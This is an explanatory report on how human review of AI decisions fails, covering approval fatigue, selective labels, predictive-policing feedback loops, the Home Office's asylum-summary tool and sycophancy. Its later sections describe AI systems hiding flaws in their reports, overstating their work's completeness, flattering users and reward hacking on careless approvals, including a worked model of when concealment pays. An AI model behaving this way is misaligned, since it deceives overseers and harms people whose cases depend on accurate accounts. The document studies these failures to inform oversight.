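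Many agents ask permission before they act. Because most requests are harmless, users start approving them without reading closely, which is known as approval fatigue. A request to delete the wrong folder looks much like the 200 harmless ones before it, so a user may approve it without noticing the mistake, and the click is still recorded as authorisation.

The rest of the argument applies Bainbridge's reasoning to software. Developers who review an agent's code instead of writing their own become less familiar with it and find even simple faults hard to fix. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A newcomer who uses agents from the start may never learn enough to supervise them. Careless approval could also affect the agents. If a company trains its agent on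 users' approvals, a tired user's click counts as success, and training may favour summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their answer is persuasive when a person has to follow an agent step by step, but less so when the agent's actions are easy to undo and the person can inspect the finished work. Mitchell and colleagues also favour reviewing related actions in batches. Some of their evidence about agents comes from users' accounts of their own declining attention, and those accounts can't show how many errors the users missed.

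### Human review as a legal safeguard

If reviewers are a weak check, laws that rely on human review offer less protection than they appear to. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Among other things, the overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and remain alert to automation bias. But if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, telling people about automation bias will not prevent it.

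Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of those algorithms have two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do the oversight the rules assign to them. The second is that the rules legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, appoint a reviewer and present the problem as solved. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that the oversight works before they use the system.

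His argument is strongest against routine review, where an official looks through case after case with no particular reason for doubt. A reviewer who handles appeals is in a better position, because the person appealing says what is wrong and may bring documents that the AI never had.

A dispute in the United States shows how human review can exempt a system from other safeguards. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The precautions include an impact assessment, adequate staff training and a way for affected people to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the Department of Homeland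 Security for avoiding the label. Several tools in the department's inventory are presumed to be high-impact under the memo, but the department says they don't qualify because staff do not rely fully on their output.

One of the tools is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department says the tower "merely alerts" agents to an item it was trained to detect. Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward who is writing in her own name, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

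Both descriptions are partly right. Agents who respond to an alert can see whether anyone is there, so they have independent evidence before they arrest somebody. But the decision to send them depends almost entirely on the tower, and an encounter with armed officers can have serious consequences even without an arrest. No one reviews the people and places that the tower did not flag. The exemption also weakens the review that justifies it, because it frees the department from precautions that include staff training.

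### Conditions for oversight that works

Defenders of human oversight reply that the failures come from badly designed jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing a reviewer is not enough by itself. The paper gives three conditions for monitoring an AI system and two for intervening.

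To monitor the system, a reviewer must be able to access the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A caseworker checking a report of hidden income, for example, needs the bank records as well as the AI's summary. An unexplained transfer must be easy to notice in those records, and she must know that families often lend each other money, so the transfer may not be income. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and acting must be feasible. If correcting the report takes two hours and her target is 30 cases a day, she has the formal power to override the AI but too little time to use it.

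These conditions correspond closely to the ways reviewers fail. Anchoring distorts their interpretation, penalties for disagreeing make them less willing to do so, and the volume of material an agent produces makes the important parts hard to notice. An employer can change some of this by designing the work differently. Gaube and colleagues also propose spreading oversight over several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI report, while a safety officer looks for patterns of error across thousands of scans and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the system. The safety officer may spot a fault that no single radiologist could see, but only if the radiologists report their corrections.

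Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They were describing oversight and did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors afterwards. They also concede much of the human-factors case, including that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, that explanations from an AI do not guarantee that anyone understands it, and that relying on AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They accept that a person may be unable to supervise systems of many interacting agents in real time, and that developers may have to build in limits on the agents' actions before deployment.

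## The view that deference erases the record of errors

When a benefits caseworker accepts a wrong AI output, she makes a bad decision and also adds a case to the record in which the AI and a person agreed. Some critics of deference worry more about the record than about the decision. They can accept that the AI is more accurate than the caseworker today and that she is right to follow it. But an institution learns whether this is still true from overrides, complaints and observed outcomes, and deference leaves it with fewer of all three. If the AI gets worse because the developer updates it or because different kinds of cases start to arrive, the institution may have no evidence of the change.

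### Ten thousand cases

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong, a true error rate of 5 per cent. At first, staff check every claim and catch 60 per cent of the errors. They find 300, so the apparent error rate is 3 per cent. Managers are satisfied and cut back on checking. Of the next 10,000 claims, staff check only 1,000, which contain about 50 errors. Because they have less practice and expect to find little, they catch only 30 per cent of these. They find about 15, so the apparent rate falls to 0.15 per cent of all claims. The AI is as accurate as before, but its apparent error rate is twenty times lower, which gives managers a reason to check even less.

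The apparent error rate is *e* × *s* × *c*, where *e* is the AI's true error rate and the other two terms describe the checking: *s* is the share of cases checked, and *c* is the share of errors in those cases that checkers catch. A careful manager would remove the effect of *s* by dividing the 15 errors by the 1,000 claims checked, which gives 1.5 per cent. Removing the effect of *c* is harder because staff can't count the errors they overlooked, so somebody has to compare a set of their decisions with ground truth.

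Now suppose the AI deteriorates until it gets a quarter of all claims wrong. A caseworker deciding alone would get only a fifth wrong, so deferring has become a mistake.

| Situation | AI errors in 10,000 cases | Cases checked | Errors caught in checked cases | Errors found | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checking | 500 | 10,000 | 60% | 300 | 3% |
| Light checking | 500 | 1,000 | 30% | 15 | 0.15% |
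| Light checking, worse AI | 2,500 | 1,000 | 30% | 75 | 0.75% |

The AI is now less accurate than the caseworker, yet its apparent error rate is a quarter of what it was under full checking. A manager who kept the checks constant would still see the number of errors found rise from 15 to 75. But if managers had cut the checks to one claim in fifty, staff would find 15 errors again and the record would show no change.

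These numbers are invented, and they show only that a record can be this misleading. Whether real records are this misleading depends on how they lose information. Checking less is the simplest way for that to happen, but there are others.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some errors leave no trace even if staff check every file, because the decision itself determines whether an outcome occurs. In the bail cases that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, for example, nobody could see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call a case's recorded outcome its label, and the *selective labels* problem arises when outcomes are seen only for cases decided one way. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

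*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines *Y\** as 1 if a defendant would fail to return after release and 0 if he would come back. *Z* is 1 if the judge releases him and 0 if she doesn't. The record contains only *Y* = *Z* × *Y\**, so a detained defendant has a 0 whatever he would have done, just like a released defendant who came back.

If a court releases 80 of 100 defendants and 8 of them fail to return, the failure rate among those released is 10 per cent. If the court had also released the other 20, all of them might have returned or none might have, so the total number of failures could have been anything from 8 to 28. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range.

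Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records is not a reliable remedy, because judges also use information that no database holds. A judge may release one of two defendants with identical records because his family came to court, and the family may be the reason he returns. The other defendant would then be less likely to return, despite having the same record. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) adds that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the database contains everything the judge knew. Such corrections give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones, so they cannot work for a kind of defendant that judges never release.

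Doctors have known a version of this problem for decades as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests whose accuracy had been checked only in patients selected for further testing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and an AI system flags 80 of them. Doctors test everyone the system flags and a share *t* of the others, chosen at random. They will find the 80 flagged cases and about 20 × *t* of the missed ones, so the system's apparent detection rate will be 80/(80 + 20*t*). This equals the true rate of 80 per cent if doctors test everyone, but it rises to 89 per cent if they test half of the unflagged patients and to about 98 per cent if they test a tenth. If doctors trust the system completely and test none of the unflagged patients, their records will contain no missed cases.

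*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where researchers have found selective labels, including child welfare, hiring, policing, credit, financial auditing and content moderation. An employer, for instance, never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

### What lenient judges reveal

Researchers can evaluate an algorithm despite selective labels if decision-makers disagree. Suppose a court assigns cases almost at random, so that a lenient judge and a strict one each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 fail to return. A researcher testing an algorithm takes the 900 people the lenient judge released, ranks them by the algorithm's risk score and removes the 100 with the highest scores, leaving 800. If 60 of the 135 failures were among those 100, then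 75 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 100. The algorithm has done better than the strict judge at choosing whom else to detain, and the researcher didn't have to guess how any detained person would have behaved.

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced this procedure under the name "contraction" and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method can test an algorithm only at release rates up to that of the most lenient judge, here 90 per cent, because nobody knows what the 100 defendants she detained would have done if released.

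The best-known application is bail decisions in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, and used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to compare its choices with theirs. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. These reductions covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could achieve them while also reducing racial disparities.

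No court ran this policy, and both figures depend partly on estimates for defendants whose outcomes nobody saw, because an algorithm that detains different people must also release some whom the judges held. The study is still strong evidence that many judges were detaining the wrong people, and supporters of deference can fairly cite it. But it was possible only because the judges used different standards. If they had all followed one algorithm with one cut-off, researchers could not have used the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what those detained by stricter judges would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also relied on judges who released people whom others would have held.

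Even with several decision-makers, the data may not settle the question. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, note that a person who gets no label under one decision-maker might have got one under another. Yet they conclude that the assumptions needed for an exact estimate of a system's error rate are overly strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* obtains only a range of possible results where judges act on unrecorded information. To get a single figure, it assumes that among defendants with the same records, release is unrelated to how they would behave, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Complete deference would satisfy the first assumption, because judges would no longer act on anything outside the record, but it would violate the second, because no defendant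 above the cut-off would have any chance of release.

Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve. Today, a number of people with different habits usually make those decisions. If an AI takes over, its successor will have to be tested on outcomes that the first AI allowed.

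### Predictions that change later observations

Selective labels hide outcomes at the time of a decision. When institutions also base their next prediction on the outcomes they do see, a small gap can grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with a model of coloured balls in an urn.

A police force has one officer, two regions, A and B, and an urn containing red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the force's current estimate of A's share of crime. The model assumes that an officer who visits a region finds crime at the true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police.

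Suppose the two regions have the same crime rate. The share of red balls should settle at one half, but instead settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the balls the urn started with. If the urn started with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The officer collects more data every day, but mostly about the region he already visits more often, and never learns that the crime rates are the same.

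If the rates differ, the urn goes to an extreme. With *n*<sub>A</sub> red and *n*<sub>B</sub> black balls, and crime rates *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub>, the next ball added will be red with probability

*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>).

The crime rate therefore counts twice, once through the balls already in the urn and once through what the officer finds. Ensign and colleagues prove that the region with more crime ends up with all the police. If A has a crime rate of 10 per cent and B has 11 per cent, B's share of the police tends to 100 per cent, although B has only slightly more than half of the crime.

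That result describes the very long run. Starting from one ball of each colour, with luck favouring neither region, B's share would reach two-thirds only after about 3,000 recorded crimes and 90 per cent only after more than 30 billion. Where regions are this similar, a police force should worry more about early luck than about the final extreme. Larger differences between regions have effects sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents as the starting balls. They used a health survey's estimates of drug use as the true crime rates, and gradually removed old balls to imitate software that trains only on recent data. The busier region should have received 56.7 per cent of the police, but it eventually received all of them.

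Crimes that residents report partly correct the distortion, since people can call the police from a region where no officer is on patrol. When reports and officers' own discoveries carry equal weight, the distortion is much milder: the formula in the paper puts the busier Oakland region at about 60 per cent, not far above the correct share. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. They also ran PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles police used at the time, on simulated crimes, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

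Their remedy is to discard some of the data. If the force sends its officer to A on 90 per cent of days, it should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes he finds there, and in B, which he visits on 10 per cent of days, it should ignore 10 per cent. The remaining incidents are then in proportion to the true rates. In the simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the correct shares, though they remained noisy. The remedy doesn't work if the officer never visits B, because there are no incidents from B to keep.

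In policing, the prediction changes what people observe, but elsewhere it can change the outcome itself. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this, which they called *performative prediction*. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, whereas in this theory the data depend on which model is used. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged. If the data respond only weakly to changes in the model, and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved, repeated retraining will lead to a stable model.

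A stable model can forecast accurately and still do harm. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more when it thinks they are likely to default, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. Suppose also that when the bank forecasts a default probability of *θ*, the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.5*θ*. A first forecast of 10 per cent produces defaults of 15 per cent. The bank retrains and forecasts 15 per cent, which produces 17.5 per cent, and after several rounds both numbers settle at 20 per cent. The forecast is now correct, but half of the defaults happen because of it. The bank can't see this unless it charges some similar borrowers the ordinary rate.

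van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that medical models can have the same flaw. Take a hypothetical hospital with 100 patients who have fast-growing tumours and 100 who have slow-growing ones. It treats everyone, and 30 of the fast group and 60 of the slow group survive for a year. A model trained on these results correctly predicts poor survival for the fast group. To spare those patients the side effects, doctors stop treating them. But the treatment was helping, and now only 10 of the 100 survive.

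The model appears to have improved, even though twenty more people have died. A common test of such a model pairs a patient who survived with one who died and measures how often the survivor had the better forecast, counting ties as half. In this example the score rises from about 0.65 to 0.77 because patients with poor forecasts now die more often. Another test would reveal a problem, because the model forecast 30 per cent survival for the fast group and only 10 per cent survived. But the hospital might then retrain the model to forecast 10 per cent, and the retrained model would pass that test too.

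Forecasts that match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using the model are not a good sign either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model has not changed the outcomes, and so has been useless for deciding on treatment. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors did not.

### When private evidence stops entering the record

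Institutions also lose information when each person sensibly follows the people before her. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an *information cascade*. Suppose that hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a small trial that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each can see what earlier hospitals decided, but not their trial results.

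The first hospital follows its own trial. The second does the same as the first if its own trial supports that decision. If its trial points the other way, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. If both adopt the treatment, the third hospital can infer that the first trial was favourable and that the second probably was. Together these outweigh an unfavourable trial of its own, so it adopts the treatment whatever its trial shows. The fourth hospital knows this, so it learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position. From the third hospital on, decisions no longer depend on the hospitals' own trials, so further adoptions add no information about whether the treatment works.

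If each trial is right 70 per cent of the time, the hospitals end up in the correct cascade about 75 per cent of the time and in the wrong one about 25 per cent. If 100 hospitals had published their trial results instead, the majority result would almost certainly have been right. One good published trial may also reverse a cascade, because everyone can work out that the consensus rests on very little evidence.

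With an accurate AI, the cascade can begin with the first reviewer. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A reviewer who cannot tell which disagreements the AI has got wrong should follow the AI whenever they disagree. If a colleague then looks at the same case, she sees the AI's answer and an approval. She cannot tell from the approval what the first reviewer thought, so she follows the AI as well.

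Suppose instead that both reviewers write down their own opinions. In 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 100, and both reviewers will disagree with it in about 64 of those. They will also both disagree with it in about 36 of the 900 cases where it is right. So when both disagree, the AI is wrong 64 per cent of the time, and a decision-maker should override it. Doing so in those 100 cases would raise accuracy from 90 to 92.8 per cent. But when each reviewer sensibly defers to the AI, the institution never has the evidence for any of those overrides.

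The gain would be smaller if the reviewers and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, as the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggests they do. But the missing opinions matter for more than individual decisions. If the AI began to fail on a new type of case, both reviewers might start to disagree with it much more often. That change would be visible within weeks in a file of their opinions but would not appear in a file of approvals.

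The report about the Chinese ship may have gained credibility in a similar way as it circulated. An officer who received it after others had acted on it could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked the manifest. The public account does not show what any recipient privately thought.

### Approvals that become training labels

An institution may later use its record of decisions to train the next version of the AI. If it treats every approved output as correct, the training data will include unnoticed errors as correct answers.

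In the example of 10,000 claims, staff under light checking correct 15 of the AI's 500 errors. The other 485 enter the training data as correct decisions. If a developer tests the same AI against these labels, it will agree with them in 9,985 cases and score 99.85 per cent. A new system that decides all 10,000 claims correctly will disagree with the labels in 485 cases and score only 95.15 per cent, so a developer who trusts the labels will keep the old one.

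Errors in training data are more dangerous when they follow a pattern than when they are random. Random errors may have little effect, because a model learns from many similar cases, most of them correctly labelled. But if the AI wrongly refuses every claimant with an unusual kind of pension, and staff approve the refusals, those refusals will form a consistent rule in the new model's training data.

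Agreement among experts normally offers some protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts consistently decide the same way, researchers can use their decisions to help make up for the missing outcomes. This is reasonable when experts reach their conclusions separately, but when they all defer to one system, their consistency mostly reflects the system's.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the danger of training agents on careless approvals as a form of reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In this case, it can do so because the person giving the score is careless. This can happen whenever training rewards approval and people approve incorrect work, even if the agent intends nothing and its developer doesn't want inattentive users.

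No one knows how often this happens. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it. A developer can break it by drawing labels from a source other than users' approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers audit approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the system, and suggest that institutions track whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A decline is hard to interpret on its own, because overrides become rarer both when an AI improves and when its reviewers stop thinking. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many errors the AI made.

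### When outcomes arrive anyway

In some fields, deference does little damage to the record of errors. A weather forecaster who accepts a computer's prediction of rain will find out the next day whether it rained. The forecast does not affect the rain, and nobody has to disagree with the computer to discover that it was wrong. A chess player who copies an engine's bad move may lose the game, and anyone can replay it later to find the mistake. Even within one field, some errors are harder to notice than others. Software crashes are obvious, but a security hole in the same program may go unnoticed for years.

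An outcome can correct an AI only if it occurs whatever the decision-maker does and someone connects it to the AI's output. Prompt feedback also seems to help people judge. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and compared their predictions with those of algorithms. Under conditions close to those of an earlier experiment, people did about as well as the algorithms. They fell particularly far behind when the researchers stopped telling them immediately whether each prediction was right. Real judges seldom get such prompt feedback. If outcomes stop arriving, an institution may lose some of its reviewers' skill as well as its evidence about the AI.

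Supporters of deference can answer that people erased the record long before AI did, since judges who detained defendants on instinct never learned what those defendants would have done if released. Following an algorithm can even let judges observe more outcomes. According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, which covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, the city's current assessment tool recommended release without bail or other conditions in 88 per cent of cases. Judges who follow such a tool see what most defendants do after release, so they learn more than they would if they ignored it and detained more people.

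This answer is right about any single judge, but it overlooks the variety among judges. Judges with different habits leave gaps in different parts of the record, and Kleinberg and colleagues used one judge's releases to fill in what another's detentions had hidden. If the judges all follow one tool, they all leave the same gap. Using several AI systems would restore the variety only if the systems made different mistakes. An institution can also follow the AI in nearly every case and still check a small audit sample, if it has the resources and the check does no harm. The argument therefore counts only against deference without any such check, and it matters most where errors would otherwise leave little trace.

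A claimant who is wrongly refused benefits may appeal, and if she wins, the agency learns of its mistake. But she may give up if she is ill, can't understand the refusal letter, or assumes that the computer must be right. Her file then looks the same as that of someone the agency rightly refused. An agency that measures its errors by counting successful appeals will therefore undercount them, especially among the people least able to appeal.

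Pre-emptive action can destroy the evidence. Boarding the Chinese ship would at least have revealed its cargo. If the military had sunk it instead, the containers would be on the seabed and no weapons parts would have reached their supposed destination. Officials could take that as proof that the operation had worked, but no parts would have arrived if the ship had been carrying machine tools either.

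## The view that AI systems themselves distort what decision-makers see

Some critics think the trouble starts before anyone defers to an AI system, because the system can distort the information people use to make decisions. In their view, AI systems leave out facts when they summarise, lean towards what the reader wants to hear, and describe their own work as more complete than it was, all of which can happen without any intention to deceive. If an AI system wrote the account of a case, a caseworker who checks every file is still checking the AI's version of the facts, even if her agency logs every outcome.

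### What a summary loses

Any summary of a long document leaves out most of it. A clerk with a highlighter selects sentences from the original, but a language model writes new ones, so it can also invent or alter facts. A careful reader can catch these errors by looking up the summary's claims in the source. To find an omission, she has to read the whole source and notice what the summary lacks, which is the work the summary was meant to save her.

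A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a man seeking asylum tells his interviewer that police held him twice, the second time after a rally. The summary says only that police held him after a rally. His written statement describes two arrests, and an official who remembers only the summary may conclude that he has changed his story.

### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

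Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses AI summaries in cases like this. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official deciding the claim. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in the claimant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind both tools.

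The Home Office tried the summarising tool on real cases between May and October 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or missing information. Staff who used the rest reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. They took 32 per cent less time, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Assessors sampled the finished decisions and found similar quality in both groups.

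The ministry concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. But the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the pilot could show only that screened summaries did no obvious harm, and it did not test what officials do with faulty ones.

The users' opinions add little evidence. Only 26 people answered the survey the ministry analysed, so the 23 per cent who lacked full confidence in the summaries were about six people. None of the officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision, but people are poor at reporting this kind of influence, as the pilots in the flight simulator were at reporting their own checking.

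The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, the Home Office was still citing the pilot's 9 per cent error rate to Parliament. An MP then asked how the ministry would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris, replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. His answer does not mention anyone screening summaries before use, as specialists had done in the pilot. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces both answers.

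Specialists have since checked 203 summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, based on results released through freedom of information requests. Illingworth does not account for the other 19. Summaries that failed or were flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
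|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second |
| Next step for failures | Removal from the pilot | Second review |

The 15 per cent figure is the 30 second-stage failures as a share of all 203 summaries. It is the better figure if the second review overrules the first, but EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group says the exact procedure is unclear. Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the specialists applied different tests, so the tool has not necessarily become worse.

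The newer test is also less suited to finding omissions. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, one of which, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth found that a low relevance score is not enough to fail a summary. A specialist could still fail it as useless for orientation, but a summary that reads well and omits the second arrest might pass.

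Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered about 0.3 per cent of summaries, based on some 70,000 cases over four months. The true share could be different, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced and the tool was in general use for only about three of those months. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the failure rate they found at the first stage has a margin of error of about six percentage points, however many summaries there were. But a small share does mean that few claimants benefit from a check. At the reported rates, between 1,500 and 2,200 of every 10,000 summaries would be faulty, and nearly all of them would go to an official unchecked.

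Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists found several times more faults in 203 summaries than caseworkers reported from all the other summaries. Some caseworkers presumably noticed a mistake, relied on the transcript and told nobody, while others may not have noticed.

The policy search tool gets even less scrutiny. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* describes how it works from the Home Office's country policy notes, which already condense longer evidence about each country. EIN reports that the Home Office has no ongoing check on the quality of what the tool writes, and that a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing had stopped. Officials are supposed to open the full note before relying on the tool's output.

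### What the claimant can see

The claimant is the person most likely to notice an omission, because she knows what she said. She is allowed to correct the record of her interview, but the Home Office does not tell her that an AI has summarised it, and she cannot see the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with the minister's statement that caseworkers must read all the evidence, because they can read both documents without comparing them.

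Barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group, a critic of the scheme, concluded in March 2026 that parts of this practice are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants do not know about the tools, EIN reported. Their legal opinion is not a court ruling.

In its defence, the Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. Its statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which also reports that the borders inspector is considering an investigation. Illingworth thinks this defence conflicts with the claimed time saving. The 23 minutes came out of time spent reviewing transcripts, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read its summary instead of the transcript.

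That claim is slightly too strong, because the pilot's timings don't show whether officials read less of the transcript or just read it faster. Some officials used the summary as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of an interview may read the transcript faster without skipping anything. The summaries in the pilot version also gave no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and some officials said this was why they saved little time.

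A claimant whom the Home Office wrongly refuses can appeal, but AI summaries have reached the appeal stage too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have received training in using Microsoft's Copilot to summarise bundles of evidence, build timelines and list the issues in dispute. The judges must not use it to analyse evidence, but they may ask it whether a draft decision has overlooked something in the evidence. This could expose omissions or create new ones.

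### Overgeneralised science and misreported news

Studies in other fields have looked more systematically at what models change when they summarise. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a summary might change "the drug reduced pain in this group of adults" to "the drug reduces pain", which leaves out who took it and implies that it will work for others.

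Three of the models, including GPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of summaries. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more common, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Such a summary would contain no invented facts, but it could lead a minister to fund a treatment for patients it was never tested on.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer everyday questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, serious sourcing faults in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent.

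These rates don't apply directly to the Home Office tool. The assistants had to find their material before describing it, so some of their errors came from searching, whereas the Home Office gives its tool the right transcript. The broadcasters also have an interest in showing that assistants mishandle their journalism. Still, sourcing was the most common serious fault, and decision-makers need sources to check anything else.

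### Why approval rewards a slanted report

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A likely cause is the way developers train models on people's ratings. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. The scores should satisfy

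probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, for instance, raters should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Accuracy affects the result only as far as raters can recognise it. If raters also like answers that agree with them or sound confident, the model will learn to give such answers.

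The same process can teach a model to hide flaws. Suppose a model has written a program that fails in some cases. Raters give 1 point to a report that seems to describe a complete success and 0.6 to one that admits the flaw. If they discover a flaw that the report left out, they give *c* points. When raters miss a hidden flaw with probability *m*, hiding it earns *m* + (1 − *m*)*c* on average, which is more than 0.6 when

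*m* > (0.6 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0, hiding a flaw scores better on average than disclosing it if raters miss more than 60 per cent of hidden flaws. A harsher penalty of *c* = −1 raises this threshold to 80 per cent. Punishing concealment therefore helps, but no penalty works if raters never find the flaw. As models take on work that raters can't easily check, *m* will tend to rise. The model doesn't need to plan to hide flaws, because training makes the kinds of report that scored well more frequent.

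In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants of the time were all sycophantic. For example, they gave up correct answers when users questioned them. In a large set of human ratings, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

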